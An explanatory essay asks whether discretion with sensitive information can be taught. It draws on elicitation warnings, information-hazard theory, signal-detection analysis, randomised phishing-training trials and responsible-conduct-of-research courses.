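# Can discretion with sensitive information be taught?

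## What discretion consists of and how teaching it could be measured

Discretion means sharing sensitive information with people who should have it and withholding it from those who should not, including in cases that no rule settles. Doctors, lawyers, civil servants, engineers who know trade secrets, and scientists whose results someone could misuse all need it. Many employers run courses meant to teach it. Researchers have tested a fair number of these courses, but a typical test covers only part of what discretion requires.

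### A question at dinner

Imagine a virologist at a conference dinner. Her laboratory has found that a small genetic change lets an animal virus infect human cells, and the paper is still months from publication. The man in the next seat, whom she has never met, is friendly, seems to know her earlier papers, and asks how the new work is going.

Her laboratory probably has a rule, perhaps that nobody gives out genetic sequences before publication. Knowing the rule is the easiest part of discretion to teach and to test. But it is little help to her at the table, because the man has not asked for a sequence.

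She also has to notice that the moment calls for care, which is difficult. Intelligence services use the word "elicitation" for drawing information out of people who do not realise that anyone is collecting it. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) warns defence contractors' staff about it in a leaflet, *Elicitation* (2021). The elicitor picks a place away from work, where the target relaxes and may be drinking. He flatters, or plays ignorant so that an academic starts teaching, or makes a false statement so that an expert will correct it. Instead of asking for a number, he may suggest a high one and a low one and ask which is closer. People answer because they want to seem polite and well informed, and because they underestimate what their information is worth. No single answer has to be secret, since unclassified details can add up over time. DCSA admits that elicitation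 can be hard to tell from innocent conversation, and nearly all conversation at a scientific dinner is presumably innocent.

If she does notice, she has to judge what harm an answer could do. The usual term for this danger is "information hazard", or infohazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined it in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In his scheme, the virologist's sequence would be a data hazard, meaning specific data that create a risk. The fact that a small change is enough would be an idea hazard, because a well-prepared person can work out the details, and others are more likely to try to repeat something once it has been shown to be possible. Even published facts can create an attention hazard when an expert points to the ones that matter, because this spares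 someone who wants to do harm a long search among possible methods. So the virologist could withhold the sequence, follow her laboratory's rule exactly, and still reveal what a capable listener most needed to know.

Withholding information can also do harm. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore the hazard, since the benefits of the information may far outweigh the harm. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can show an adversary where to look. If the man at the table develops vaccines, perhaps he should hear about the result soon.

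If she decides not to tell him, she has to hold back while a pleasant person waits for an answer, and Bostrom remarks that anyone with a good idea is tempted to share it. The FBI (2011) suggests preparing talking points that disclose nothing sensitive, replying to a question with a question, or changing the topic. She could rehearse all of this as she rehearses a talk, which is some reason to hope that people can learn this part too, although rehearsal will not help her much if her real aim is to impress him.

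How much a person has to judge for herself depends on whether someone has already marked the information as secret. The philosopher Sissela Bok, quoted in Lee's *Bok*, defines keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information about it, or evidence of it, from reaching that person. (An abrupt silence can be evidence, since it can confirm that there is something to hide.) An employee with a classified file only has to recognise the situation and keep quiet, because an official has already done the judging, but anyone who knows unmarked information has to judge it themselves. Courses on passwords and classified documents deal mostly with designated secrets, so their success would not show whether people can learn to judge information that carries no label.

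In 1983, the psychologist James Rest proposed a similar list of processes, all four of which must be active before anyone acts morally. Moral sensitivity is awareness of how one's actions affect other people, often pieced together from partial cues. Moral judgement is working out which action is best justified. Moral motivation is putting moral values ahead of others, such as career or loyalty. Moral character and competence are the persistence, self-control and practical skill to follow through. *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002), a report by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, based its advice on teaching research ethics on these four processes.

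Noticing and judging correspond fairly well to sensitivity and judgement. Holding back corresponds to two components, and separating them is useful because a virologist who would rather impress her neighbour than keep quiet has a different problem from one who means to keep quiet but gives way when she is tired. Knowledge of rules is not a separate component. The committee counts learning the rules and recognising when they apply as part of sensitivity. The components also don't run in a fixed order, since motivation can affect sensitivity. For example, someone eager to talk is less likely to see a question as a risk.

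The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council concluded from studies in several professions that ethical sensitivity can be measured reliably, that instruction can raise it, and that it is distinct from the ability to reason about ethical issues. A more recent article on law teaching, *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience*, also treats noticing an ethical issue as separate from ethical reasoning and a precondition for it. An exam question that begins "A stranger asks you about unpublished results" therefore doesn't test sensitivity, because it points out the problem to the student. A test of sensitivity has to supply clues without naming the problem. The Institute and Council give the example of five videotaped school scenes, each containing five to nine acts of intolerance by professionals, which the viewer has to pick out unaided.

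### Skill, trait or norm

There are three plausible answers to the question whether courses can produce discretion, and each makes a prediction that a study could contradict.

If discretion is a skill, like reading an X-ray, employees randomly assigned to a good course should afterwards behave differently at work from those who were not. What they learned should also transfer, which Grossman (2011) describes as applying it, generalising it and maintaining it. For example, a virologist who practised on emails in March should be more discreet at a dinner in November. Maintenance is a serious hurdle. *The A to Z of Information Elicitation*, a guide from the British security research centre CREST, cites a finding that information campaigns about telephone fraudsters who try to get information from staff worked after one week but were useless after two. A trial that ended after the first week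 would have missed this decline.

Or discretion may be a trait, a lasting difference between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* explains traits with the example of temperance. A temperate person shows restraint over time in the same kind of situation, such as eating at restaurants, and also across other relevant situations, such as drinking or eating alone. By the same standard, an indiscreet person would gossip about colleagues, forward confidential emails and talk too freely at dinner, and would still do so a year later. If people are this consistent, an employer would do better to choose staff carefully than to train them.

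The remaining possibility is that people follow workplace norms, meaning what they see others do and what they expect approval or punishment for. Discretion should then change when someone moves to another laboratory or gets a new supervisor, even without a course. If everyone at the table is trading unpublished results, the virologist will probably trade hers. Comparing workplaces is a weak test of this prediction because people choose their employers, so a difference may only reflect who joined. Following the same people through a change of laboratory or supervisor gives better evidence.

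All three can be true at once. Psychologists treat a trait largely as a matter of rank. *Understanding Moral Character Through Context*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes the assumption that the most and least honest people keep those positions from one observation to the next. A course could make everyone somewhat more careful without changing the ranking. Traits and circumstances also interact. In *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, 114 people had a chance to cheat for gain, in conditions that encouraged or discouraged cheating. Both the conditions and the participants' personalities predicted who was honest, and personality mattered more in some conditions than in others. The answer may also differ between the steps of discretion. Training might improve noticing, while holding back might depend mostly on temperament and the company one keeps.

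### What an evaluation can measure

Most evaluations of training use some version of a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick published in 1959 and 1960, with four levels: reactions, learning, behaviour and results. For discretion it helps to split learning in two, which gives a ladder like this:

- **Satisfaction.** The virologist says that she liked the course, or found it useful.
- **Knowledge.** She can state the rule in a quiz.
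- **Judgement on paper.** She chooses well in a written case or a role play, where she knows that someone is testing her.
- **Behaviour.** She answers well at the dinner.

The top level of Kirkpatrick's model of training evaluation is results, which for discretion would mean fewer harmful leaks. Serious leaks are rare and some are never discovered, so few employers could learn much from counting them.

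Evaluators have tended to measure only trainees' reactions because that is cheapest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) cites industry figures from the mid-1990s showing that over 90% of courses measured reactions, about a third measured learning, and about 10% measured behaviour. Alliger and colleagues pooled 111 correlations from 34 studies of workplace training of all kinds and found only weak links between reactions, learning and behaviour. (A correlation of 0 means that one score is no help in predicting the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.) Liking a course correlated at 0.02 with knowledge immediately afterwards and at 0.07 with later behaviour on the job. Job behaviour correlated at 0.11 with knowledge right after the course and at 0.18 with skill demonstrated during it. A correlation of 0.11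 means that test scores account for about 1% of the differences in later behaviour.

These correlations are weak partly because the two measures in a study often covered different material. The average correlation was 0.16 where both stuck closely to the course content and 0.04 where only one did. A course could also improve everyone's behaviour by the same amount without producing any correlation. Even so, a quiz score is poor evidence of what a particular person will do. Job behaviour correlated more strongly with trainees' own opinions of how useful the course would be (0.18) than with their test scores. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees who answer such a question are considering the workplace they will return to and whether they will be able to use what they learned there.

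Researchers compare courses by effect size, written *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If trained staff average 75 points on a test, untrained staff average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. In *Effectiveness of training in organizations*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues pooled studies of workplace training in general and found an average *d* of 0.63 for learning and 0.62 for behaviour. A reasonable yardstick for any course in discretion is therefore an effect of about 0.6, which means the average trained person does better than roughly 73% of untrained people.

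These averages don't show that behaviour changes as much as knowledge does, because they come from different collections of studies. Grossman reports that Arthur and colleagues found substantially smaller effects on later behaviour at work than on learning. Grossman also repeats a 1982 estimate that only 10% of training expenditure carries over to the job, but that figure is too old and too round to rely on.

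An effect size is also hard to interpret without a control group of similar people who do not take the course. Staff may grow more careful because a leak was in the news, or do better on a quiz because they have seen it before. If an employer sends people on a course after a bad lapse, most of them will improve anyway, since an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more normal one. A control group that takes the same quizzes over the same period would show these changes too. Assigning places on the course by lot keeps the careful people from ending up in one group.

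Studies of professional ethics courses often lack this protection. Fewer than half of the studies in the review *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* had a control group (11), and only 8 followed people up later. *Outcome of a research ethics training workshop among clinicians and scientists* describes a workshop at a Nigerian university that was evaluated without a comparison group. The researchers concede that quiz answers may or may not predict how people apply the principles in their own work. They add that it is hard to see what other than the training could have changed the answers, though familiarity with the questions could have.

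### Telling caution from judgement

A randomised trial that measures actual behaviour can still mislead if it counts only one kind of mistake. Suppose staff decide, item by item, what to share with an outsider, and the evaluator knows which items are dangerous and which are harmless.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous items withheld | 60% | 80% |
| Harmless items withheld | 20% | 40% |
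| Discrimination (d′) | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |

After the course, staff leak 20% of the dangerous items, down from 40%, but they also refuse to discuss twice the share of harmless ones. An evaluator who looked only at the dangerous items would report that the course had halved leaks. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, explains both changes.

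The theory assumes that every item gives a person some feeling of danger. Dangerous items give a stronger feeling on average, but the feelings vary, so a dangerous item can feel safer than a harmless one. On a scale of suspicion, the feelings form two overlapping bell curves, one for dangerous items and one for harmless items. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks, or how well the person tells the two kinds of item apart. The threshold is the point on the scale above which the person withholds an item. Withholding a dangerous item is a hit, and withholding a harmless one is a false alarm.

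The formula for discrimination is d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. (Despite the similar symbol, *d* compares two groups of people, whereas d′ compares two kinds of item.) Before the course, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. After the course, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′, the distance between the curves, is again about 1.1. The course has made people more cautious without improving their judgement. Their threshold has dropped by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, so they now withhold on less suspicion. If the course had raised hits to 80% and kept false alarms at 20%, d′ would have risen to about 1.7.

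Caution may be worth having. Suppose that 50 items in every 1,000 are dangerous. Before the course, staff let out 20 dangerous items and withhold 190 harmless ones. Afterwards, they let out 10 dangerous items and withhold 380 harmless ones. Preventing ten leaks has meant withholding 190 more harmless items. That is well worth it if one leak could help somebody start an epidemic, but not if the leaks are merely embarrassing and colleagues need the harmless items for their work. Either way, an employer who wants more caution could try asking for it, and may not need a course.

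Subtracting one percentage from the other does not reliably separate the two quantities. If people withhold 5% of harmless items and 29% of dangerous ones, the gap is 24 points. If they then lower their threshold until they withhold 20% and 60%, the gap grows to 40 points, but d′ stays at about 1.1. The psychologist Philip Higham warns that researchers who compare average ratings in a similar way have wrongly concluded that a course improved discrimination.

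He was thinking of research on games that teach people to spot fake news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of two such games, Bad News and Go Viral!. They used a method that, unlike d′, does not assume the two bell curves have the same width. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players became more likely to call any news false but no better at telling true from fake. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, later reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. The later analysis is much larger and probably deserves more weight, though the choice of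 test items may explain some of the disagreement. It is fair evidence that training can improve discrimination in at least one task.

The training method seems to matter. In the experiments in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation*, players who also did exercises with feedback were better at telling real news from misinformation than those who only played the game, mainly because they got better at recognising real news. A course in discretion that copied this would spend much of its time on information that is harmless to share, and would tell people when they had kept quiet for no reason.

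Security training is seldom analyzed this way. Martin (2019), in *Phishing in Dark Waters*, knew of no earlier work that had separated its effects on discrimination and threshold. Martin's study at the Texas Department of Transportation found that information-based training affected the two differently. A trainer who sends staff a fake phishing email (a message that poses as coming from a trusted sender) at least knows that it is fake. No one knows the right answer for the virologist's result, and experts disagree about how dangerous a given piece of information is. An evaluator could test only items on which experts agree, but those are likely to be the easy ones.

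## Noticing a risk in routine work: trials of security awareness training

Employers test on a large scale whether staff notice risks by sending them fake phishing emails and counting who clicks. The emails arrive unannounced on an ordinary working day, so clicks measure how staff behave during routine work. Several large organisations have let researchers randomly choose which staff receive training. These trials probably provide the best evidence on whether a course can make people notice a risk at work, and most of that evidence is discouraging.

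### How the training is meant to work

Most employers use an annual course, embedded training, or both. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes how UC San Diego Health, a medical centre with about 20,000 staff, uses both.

The annual course is compulsory and online. The personnel system assigns it to new employees soon after they arrive, and again 365 days after they finish it. They watch videos about security threats, mostly ways of tricking people, and answer quiz questions. The course can prevent an employee who took it in March from clicking a malicious link in October only if the employee learned the warning signs, still remembers them, and thinks of them while working through a full inbox.

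Embedded training begins with a fake email that says, for instance, that the recipient must follow a link to fix a problem with her account. She gets the training only if she clicks the link, which opens a web page saying that she has failed a test and explaining how to recognise such emails. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues proposed this method, drawing on the idea from research on learning that people learn best by doing a task and getting feedback at once. The lesson ought to interest the recipient because she has just made a real mistake, and it should lead her to stop and look for the signs the next time she gets an urgent email with a link.

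Both methods mainly supply knowledge, so they should work best if people click because they don't know the signs. More lessons may not help much if people know the signs but aren't looking for them.

In early laboratory studies, volunteers who took embedded training got better at spotting phishing, in one study after spending 15 minutes on the material. Employers also have reasons to train staff that have little to do with results. US health privacy law requires healthcare organisations to run security awareness training, and the US health department recommends monthly phishing simulations to all but the smallest.

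### Large gains in knowledge, uncertain gains in behaviour

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies of cybersecurity training of all kinds. The average effect on knowledge, attitudes and other supposed causes of behaviour was *d* = 1.02, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 85% of untrained people. That is well above the 0.63 that Arthur and colleagues found for learning in workplace training generally. The average effect on behaviour was only 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80), which puts the average trained person ahead of about 64% of untrained people.

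Prümmer and colleagues' conclusion that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour seems too strong. The interval for behaviour includes both zero and 0.62, the average effect of ordinary workplace training on behaviour, so these studies don't establish whether security courses have no effect or a typical one. The intervals for knowledge and behaviour also overlap a little. It is safer to conclude that security courses raise test scores a great deal but may not change behaviour as much.

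The behaviour studies are also mixed. Prümmer explains in *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, that 33 studies measured behaviour in some form, but some only asked participants what they did. Games and presentations had larger effects than discussions, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Pooling more studies like these would probably not settle much. A few very large trials in real workplaces give a more precise answer, at least for phishing.

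### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails that UC San Diego Health sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital had randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while those who clicked in the other four groups got a lesson. Each group's lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise with questions, and it either gave general advice or discussed the email the employee had just fallen for.

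There were ten different emails, or lures, and the order in which people received them also varied at random. Clicking the link counted as a failure. The table gives the results for five of the lures.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
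| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten lures, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with training than without. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. After adjusting for lure, month and earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that the odds of failing were 9.5% lower in the training groups, with an interval from 5% to 14%. But the effect is tiny. Converted from odds in the standard way, it is a *d* of roughly 0.06, about a tenth of what an ordinary workplace course achieves.

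The choice of lure mattered far more. The failure rate across all recipients ranged from 1.8% for the Outlook password email to 30.8% for the one about vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation email in January, ran a course, and sent the password email in June would see clicks fall by more than 90% and would probably credit the course. Many of the encouraging studies in real organisations followed staff over time in this way, without an untrained group for comparison.

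Embedded training reaches few employees at a time because only those who click get a lesson. In a typical month about one in ten clicked, although more than half clicked at least once over the eight months. The 1.7-point figure is an average across everyone in the training groups, including people who never saw a lesson. It is the right figure for an employer deciding whether to buy the programme, but it may understate how much a lesson helps someone who reads it.

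Few people read the lesson. Between 37% and 51% of visits to its page, depending on the group, lasted zero seconds, though software that blocks the timer may account for some of these. More than three quarters lasted under a minute, and employees formally completed only 24% of lessons. They were no less likely to complete a repeat lesson than their first, so they seem to have had little interest from the start rather than to have grown tired of the exercise.

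Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one and left it unfinished. This is the trial's most hopeful result but also its least secure, because the hospital assigned only the type of lesson at random. Employees chose whether to finish, and someone who answers every question on a security page is probably a more careful reader of email to begin with. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that if careful people were the whole explanation, those who finished a page of plain text should have done better too, and they did not. That is some evidence that the exercises helped. However, finishing the text only required scrolling down and pressing a button, while finishing the exercise required answering all the questions, so the people who finished the exercise may have been more conscientious. To settle the matter,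 an employer would have to assign completion at random.

Even if the 19% were entirely due to learning, it could explain little of the overall benefit, because so few employees finished. The four kinds of lesson also produced about the same average improvement. Perhaps most of the benefit came from staff in the training groups finding out that they had clicked on a fake. Staff in the control group saw an error message and may have thought no more about it.

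The annual course did no better. Employees who had completed it within the past month failed about as often as those who had completed it more than a year earlier. Each extra 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of failing by 0.998, a negligible change that, if anything, favours those who took it longest ago. Because everyone had to take the course, this comparison could not detect a benefit that lasts for years without fading. But other studies show that security knowledge fades, so a course that worked by improving knowledge should have helped recent participants most.

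### Lessons, threats and reminders

A trial at another company found that embedded training made employees more vulnerable to phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees for 15 months, during which the company sent each of them eight fake emails. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a lesson if they took a dangerous action, such as typing a password into the fake site, and the other half saw none. Employees in the lesson half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 in the other half, and took 27% more dangerous actions (2,730 against 2,155).

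Lain and colleagues suggest that the lesson gave people a false sense of security. Some employees interviewed later at a partner company had mistaken the training page for a protective feature that had stopped a real attack. The researchers also caution that they tested only one way of delivering voluntary training, so the result does not show that all lessons do harm.

The same trial also tested a much simpler measure, a short warning above the fake emails, styled like Outlook's own, that the message looked suspicious. Staff without warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group with the short warning clicked 1,427 times, almost two thirds fewer. A longer warning that gave reasons worked about equally well. No lesson in these trials came close to reducing clicks by as much. However, staff who saw the warning didn't have to notice the risk themselves, and the method depends on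 software that can recognise a doubtful email. People get no such warning when they talk to a stranger at a conference dinner.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tested which part of embedded training helps. They sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company and studied those who had already fallen for at least one. Some had received the usual lesson. Others got only an email the next morning warning them that a second failure would mean mandatory training. A control group never learned that they had failed.

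In the control group, 7.9% of these people entered a password on all three fake sites, compared with 0.7% of those who got the lesson and 1.5% of those who got the warning email. The lesson and the warning did not differ significantly on this measure, but the warning was better at preventing repeated clicks. Of those who got the warning, 6.6% clicked on all three emails, compared with 12.6% of those who got the lesson. Adding the lesson to the warning brought no clear benefit. Each group had only 127 to 151 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

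Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a periodic reminder and that its content contributes little. The second claim is better supported than the first. Their warning email also threatened a consequence and copied in the employee's manager, so fear of looking bad to the manager could explain the result equally well. The study had no group that received a friendly reminder without the threat or the copy to the manager.

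The interviews with 25 employees do support the idea that they did not lack knowledge. Almost all of those who had seen the lesson said they had not gone through it. The few who had read it felt they already knew its content, yet they had fallen for all three emails. They blamed the volume of email and the pressure of work. One said he simply opens mail and follows links because that is how he works. These employees illustrate the gap between sensitivity and reasoning, since they could list the signs of phishing when asked in an interview but were not thinking about phishing when the email arrived.

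If training mainly makes people more alert, its benefit should fade quickly, which might explain why the trials disagree. The fake emails came at least two weeks apart in the Swiss study, where training clearly helped people who had already failed. They came about once a month in San Diego, where training helped slightly, and about once every two months in the 15-month trial, where it did not help at all. Lain and colleagues make a similar point about the spacing of earlier studies. The pattern is suggestive, but the trials also differed in their lessons, lures and whom they counted.

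An older randomised trial fits the generally poor record of this training. Deanna Caputo and colleagues sent three rounds of fake emails and gave people in one group a page of written training each time they fell for one. Ho and colleagues report that this group fell for the emails about as often as people with no training.

Knowledge lasts only slightly longer than alertness. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which quiz scores rose right after a course but returned to their old level within four to five months, and another in which the gain disappeared after one month. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, participants in a 2020 study were still better at telling real emails from fraudulent ones four months after training than they had been before it, but not after six months. By any of these figures, someone who takes a course once a year goes without its benefit for at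 least half the year.

### Is the delivery to blame?

A defender of training can accept all of these results and still argue that the idea is sound, because most employees closed the lesson within seconds and so barely received the training. Employers may need to make people finish the lesson, write better lessons, or train more often. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, describe the value of phishing simulations as hotly debated, and the experts they brought together discuss why many programmes fail to change behaviour and how to measure them better. Researchers have tested some of the predictions that follow from this defence.

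Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested whether training works when staff complete it. The training was mandatory at the American financial technology company they studied, the company tracked who finished, and the analysis covered 12,511 people who completed the whole study. One group watched videos and took a quiz. Another did the same and then practised spotting suspicious details in sample phishing emails and using the button to report them. Everyone received one fake phishing email within three months. The click rate was 10.6% after the videos, 10.4% after the videos and exercises, and 9.8% in a control group that had not yet had any training.

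This result weakens the defence, but it is less decisive than the title suggests. Regulations required the company to train nearly everyone, which left only 462 people in the control group and a margin of error on the difference of almost three percentage points either way. The trial makes a large average benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed an improvement as small as the 1.7 points in San Diego.

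Rozema and Davis's study also contains a hint in favour of training. They graded their lures with a scale from the US standards institute NIST, which is based on the number of visible clues in an email and how well its story fits the recipient's work. The click rate rose from 7.0% on easy lures to 15.0% on hard ones, and training seemed to do relatively better on the hard ones. The statistical test for this difference gave p = 0.014, which Rozema and Davis call non-significant, though it would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is still uncertain because probably fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard lure. Training also appeared to increase clicks on easy lures, which makes little sense if people had learned the clues. The result should be checked in a trial with a proper control group.

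Making the people who fail most take lessons has not worked well either. In the Swiss study, mandatory training after a second failure had no detectable benefit. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 2019 study at an American healthcare organisation, which required anyone who had clicked on at least five of 15 fake emails to take a course. The researchers found no substantial effect on click rates. Over the next five rounds, the people sent on the course still clicked more often than their colleagues, as they had before it. In San Diego, the total time people spent on lessons was unrelated to how they did later.

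*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 rounds of fake emails between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson page, but the pages differed. Clicking and seeing the page made people an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next fake email. The range is wide because it is hard to separate the effect of a click from lasting differences between people, which accounted for most repeat clicking.

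The design of the page seemed to matter a good deal. By the higher of the two estimates, clicking and then seeing a page with none of the coded features raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 percentage points. If the page discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and also urged people to report suspicious messages, the increase was about 0.1 points, effectively zero. Pages that marked up the clues in the email itself did slightly worse than pages that didn't.

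This partly supports the defenders, since a badly designed lesson may do harm that a better one avoids. But even the best pages only brought clickers back to where they would have been had they not clicked. Hydari and colleagues also did not assign the pages at random, and with only 17 campaigns, the effect of a page's design is hard to separate from the effects of the campaign's other features.

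The study's finding on transfer is more troubling for training itself. The study recorded which persuasion tricks each email used, such as urgency, authority or an offer of money. A click raised the chance of another click by 11.1 percentage points when the next email used identical tricks, and by 4.1 points when it shared none. If the lesson given straight after a click had taught people to resist what had just fooled them, it should have helped most when the tricks were the same. People seem to have particular weaknesses, and the lesson did not remove them.

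The remaining defence of training is that it has to be continuous. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports on a year of monthly fake emails and regular training for more than 1,300 staff in 20 organisations, in which the share of people who fell for the emails halved within six months. If training caused the drop, it worked far better than in any of the randomised trials. But the researchers measured progress against a round of emails in January, before the training began, and they used random assignment to stop colleagues from warning one another about the tests, not to create an untrained group. Each employee also got a different email each time, and in the San Diego trial one lure fooled 17 times as many people as another, so the halving is weak evidence by itself.

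Another approach is to put people in the right frame of mind instead of teaching them. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, by Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment at a Norwegian hospital. Some staff filled in a questionnaire with a message meant to make them uncomfortable about the gap between their beliefs about security and their behaviour. Later, 14 of the 32 people who had read the message clicked on a fake email (44%), against 22 of the 34 who had filled in the questionnaire without it (65%). The difference is large, but with so few people chance could have produced it, and Yeng and colleagues say that it does not establish a reliable effect.

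The defenders are right that the delivery is poor, but completion alone would not fix it. Mandatory courses that people finished produced no visible average benefit, and many people who click already know what the courses teach. Interactive practice and prompts that arrive close to the moment of decision still look promising. An employer who wants either should test it against an untrained group of several thousand people, because the benefit is likely to be small.

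### From clicking a link to telling a secret

Even a course that stopped people from clicking on phishing links might not make them discreet. An employee who types her password into a fake site thinks she is logging in to her own company's system. But people often reveal sensitive information deliberately. A scientist might tell an old friend about a colleague's unpublished result because it makes a good story. He knows who the friend is and that the result is unpublished, so getting better at detecting impostors would not change what he does.

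Elicitation lies somewhere between the two. The virologist's neighbour at dinner may be lying about who he is or why he is asking, as a phishing email does, but she still has to decide how much to say. The phishing trials are therefore most relevant to whether she will notice what he is doing, and they suggest that a yearly course on elicitation would help very little, particularly if she took it months ago. Her situation is harder in one respect, because a suspicious email usually contains some visible flaw and a skilled elicitor may show none. It may be easier in another, because she probably talks to fewer strangers in an evening than an office worker gets emails in a morning, and might have attention to spare. Nobody can tell from click rates which of these differences matters more.

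The trials also don't test judgement, because every fake email is hostile and should be left alone. The main outcome in San Diego was the share of fake emails that people clicked on, so an employee who became afraid of all links, including genuine ones from the payroll office, would have counted as a success. The 1.7-point difference could mean that staff got better at telling fake emails from genuine ones, became more suspicious of all emails, or both. An employer may not mind extra suspicion of email, since staff can usually check with the sender, but it would be a serious loss to research if researchers refused to talk to anyone.

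Studies that record actual disclosures come closer to measuring discretion. *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011) describes an experiment in which callers telephoned 50 bank employees and used friendly conversation to try to get the user names and passwords for their personal online banking. Sixteen employees (32%) gave both, another eight gave only the user name, and the remaining 26 gave neither. The experiment was small, took place at a single bank and did not test any training. It is still informative because a banking password is a clear case of a designated secret and bank staff presumably know not to share one, so the employees who disclosed theirs probably did not lack knowledge either.

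A trial of training for discretion could use the same method, with calls to trained and untrained staff and some harmless requests mixed in. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment on vishing, or phishing by telephone, that has some of the features such a trial would need. An AI system called participants who were playing a company secretary and had to help callers. The participants held some public information and some sensitive information, including executives' direct telephone numbers and the secretary's own password. An evaluator could use this set-up to count both the secrets people gave away and the harmless requests they refused, which phishing tests can't do. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about the purpose of the study, since people who expect a trick are likely to be more guarded. However, participants in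 a role play don't risk losing a real customer by being unhelpful or a real job by being careless.

Chatbots raise a related problem, because people type things into them that they might not tell a person. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive topic, and the researchers confirmed that participants tended to share too much. Letting some participants edit the transcript at the end with an AI tool reduced the identifying detail they disclosed without making the interviews less useful. As with the warnings above suspicious emails, the improvement came from a prompt at the right moment rather than a course. But the details were the participants' own, so they had a personal reason to remove them. An employee who pastes a client's contract into a chatbot for a quick summary is giving away somebody else's secret, and may feel much less need to check it.

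## Reasoning through a described case: responsible-conduct courses

Courses in the responsible conduct of research cover ethical problems in scientists' own work, such as disputes over authorship, conflicts of interest, confidential data and misconduct by colleagues. They spread in the United States in the early 1990s, when serious cases of misconduct led government bodies to make training a condition of research grants. Many universities elsewhere now require doctoral students to take one. Unlike in a phishing test, where employees have to notice the threat themselves, the teacher usually describes the problem and the student has to work out what to do about it. Evaluations of these courses therefore mostly show how well students judge cases described to them, and there are enough evaluations for several meta-analyses.

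### From rules to strategies

The simplest responsible-conduct courses are lectures about rules. Since 2014, KU Leuven in Belgium has required new doctoral students to attend a three-hour session with 200 to 400 people in the hall. Five lecturers take turns covering research ethics, data management, plagiarism, conflicts of interest and publication.

"Sensemaking" courses teach researchers how to think through complicated situations. Their designers believe that researchers often go wrong by misreading them, especially when they are upset or stand to gain from one answer. In *Professional Decision-Making in Research (PDR)*, DuBois, Chibnall and colleagues (2015) sum up the remedies as five strategies, abbreviated SMART: seek help, manage your emotions, anticipate consequences, recognise rules and context, and test your assumptions and motives.

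*How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) quotes a good example from an existing test. A researcher reviewing a manuscript for a journal finds a new insight in it that bears on a paper she is writing. What should she do? Suppose she is the virologist from the conference dinner, and the insight is another group's unpublished discovery about the virus she studies.

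She is probably alarmed that the other group may publish first. To manage that emotion, she might leave both papers alone until the next day. The rules are fairly clear. The journal sent her the manuscript in confidence, so she may not use the discovery or pass it on. Testing her motives is harder. She may tell herself that she would have had the same idea within a month, or find faults in the manuscript that would delay its publication. She could ask whether she would be as strict with a paper that did not compete with hers. If she thinks about consequences, she may realise that suddenly changing her laboratory's experiments would make her students curious, and that a clever student might guess the reason.

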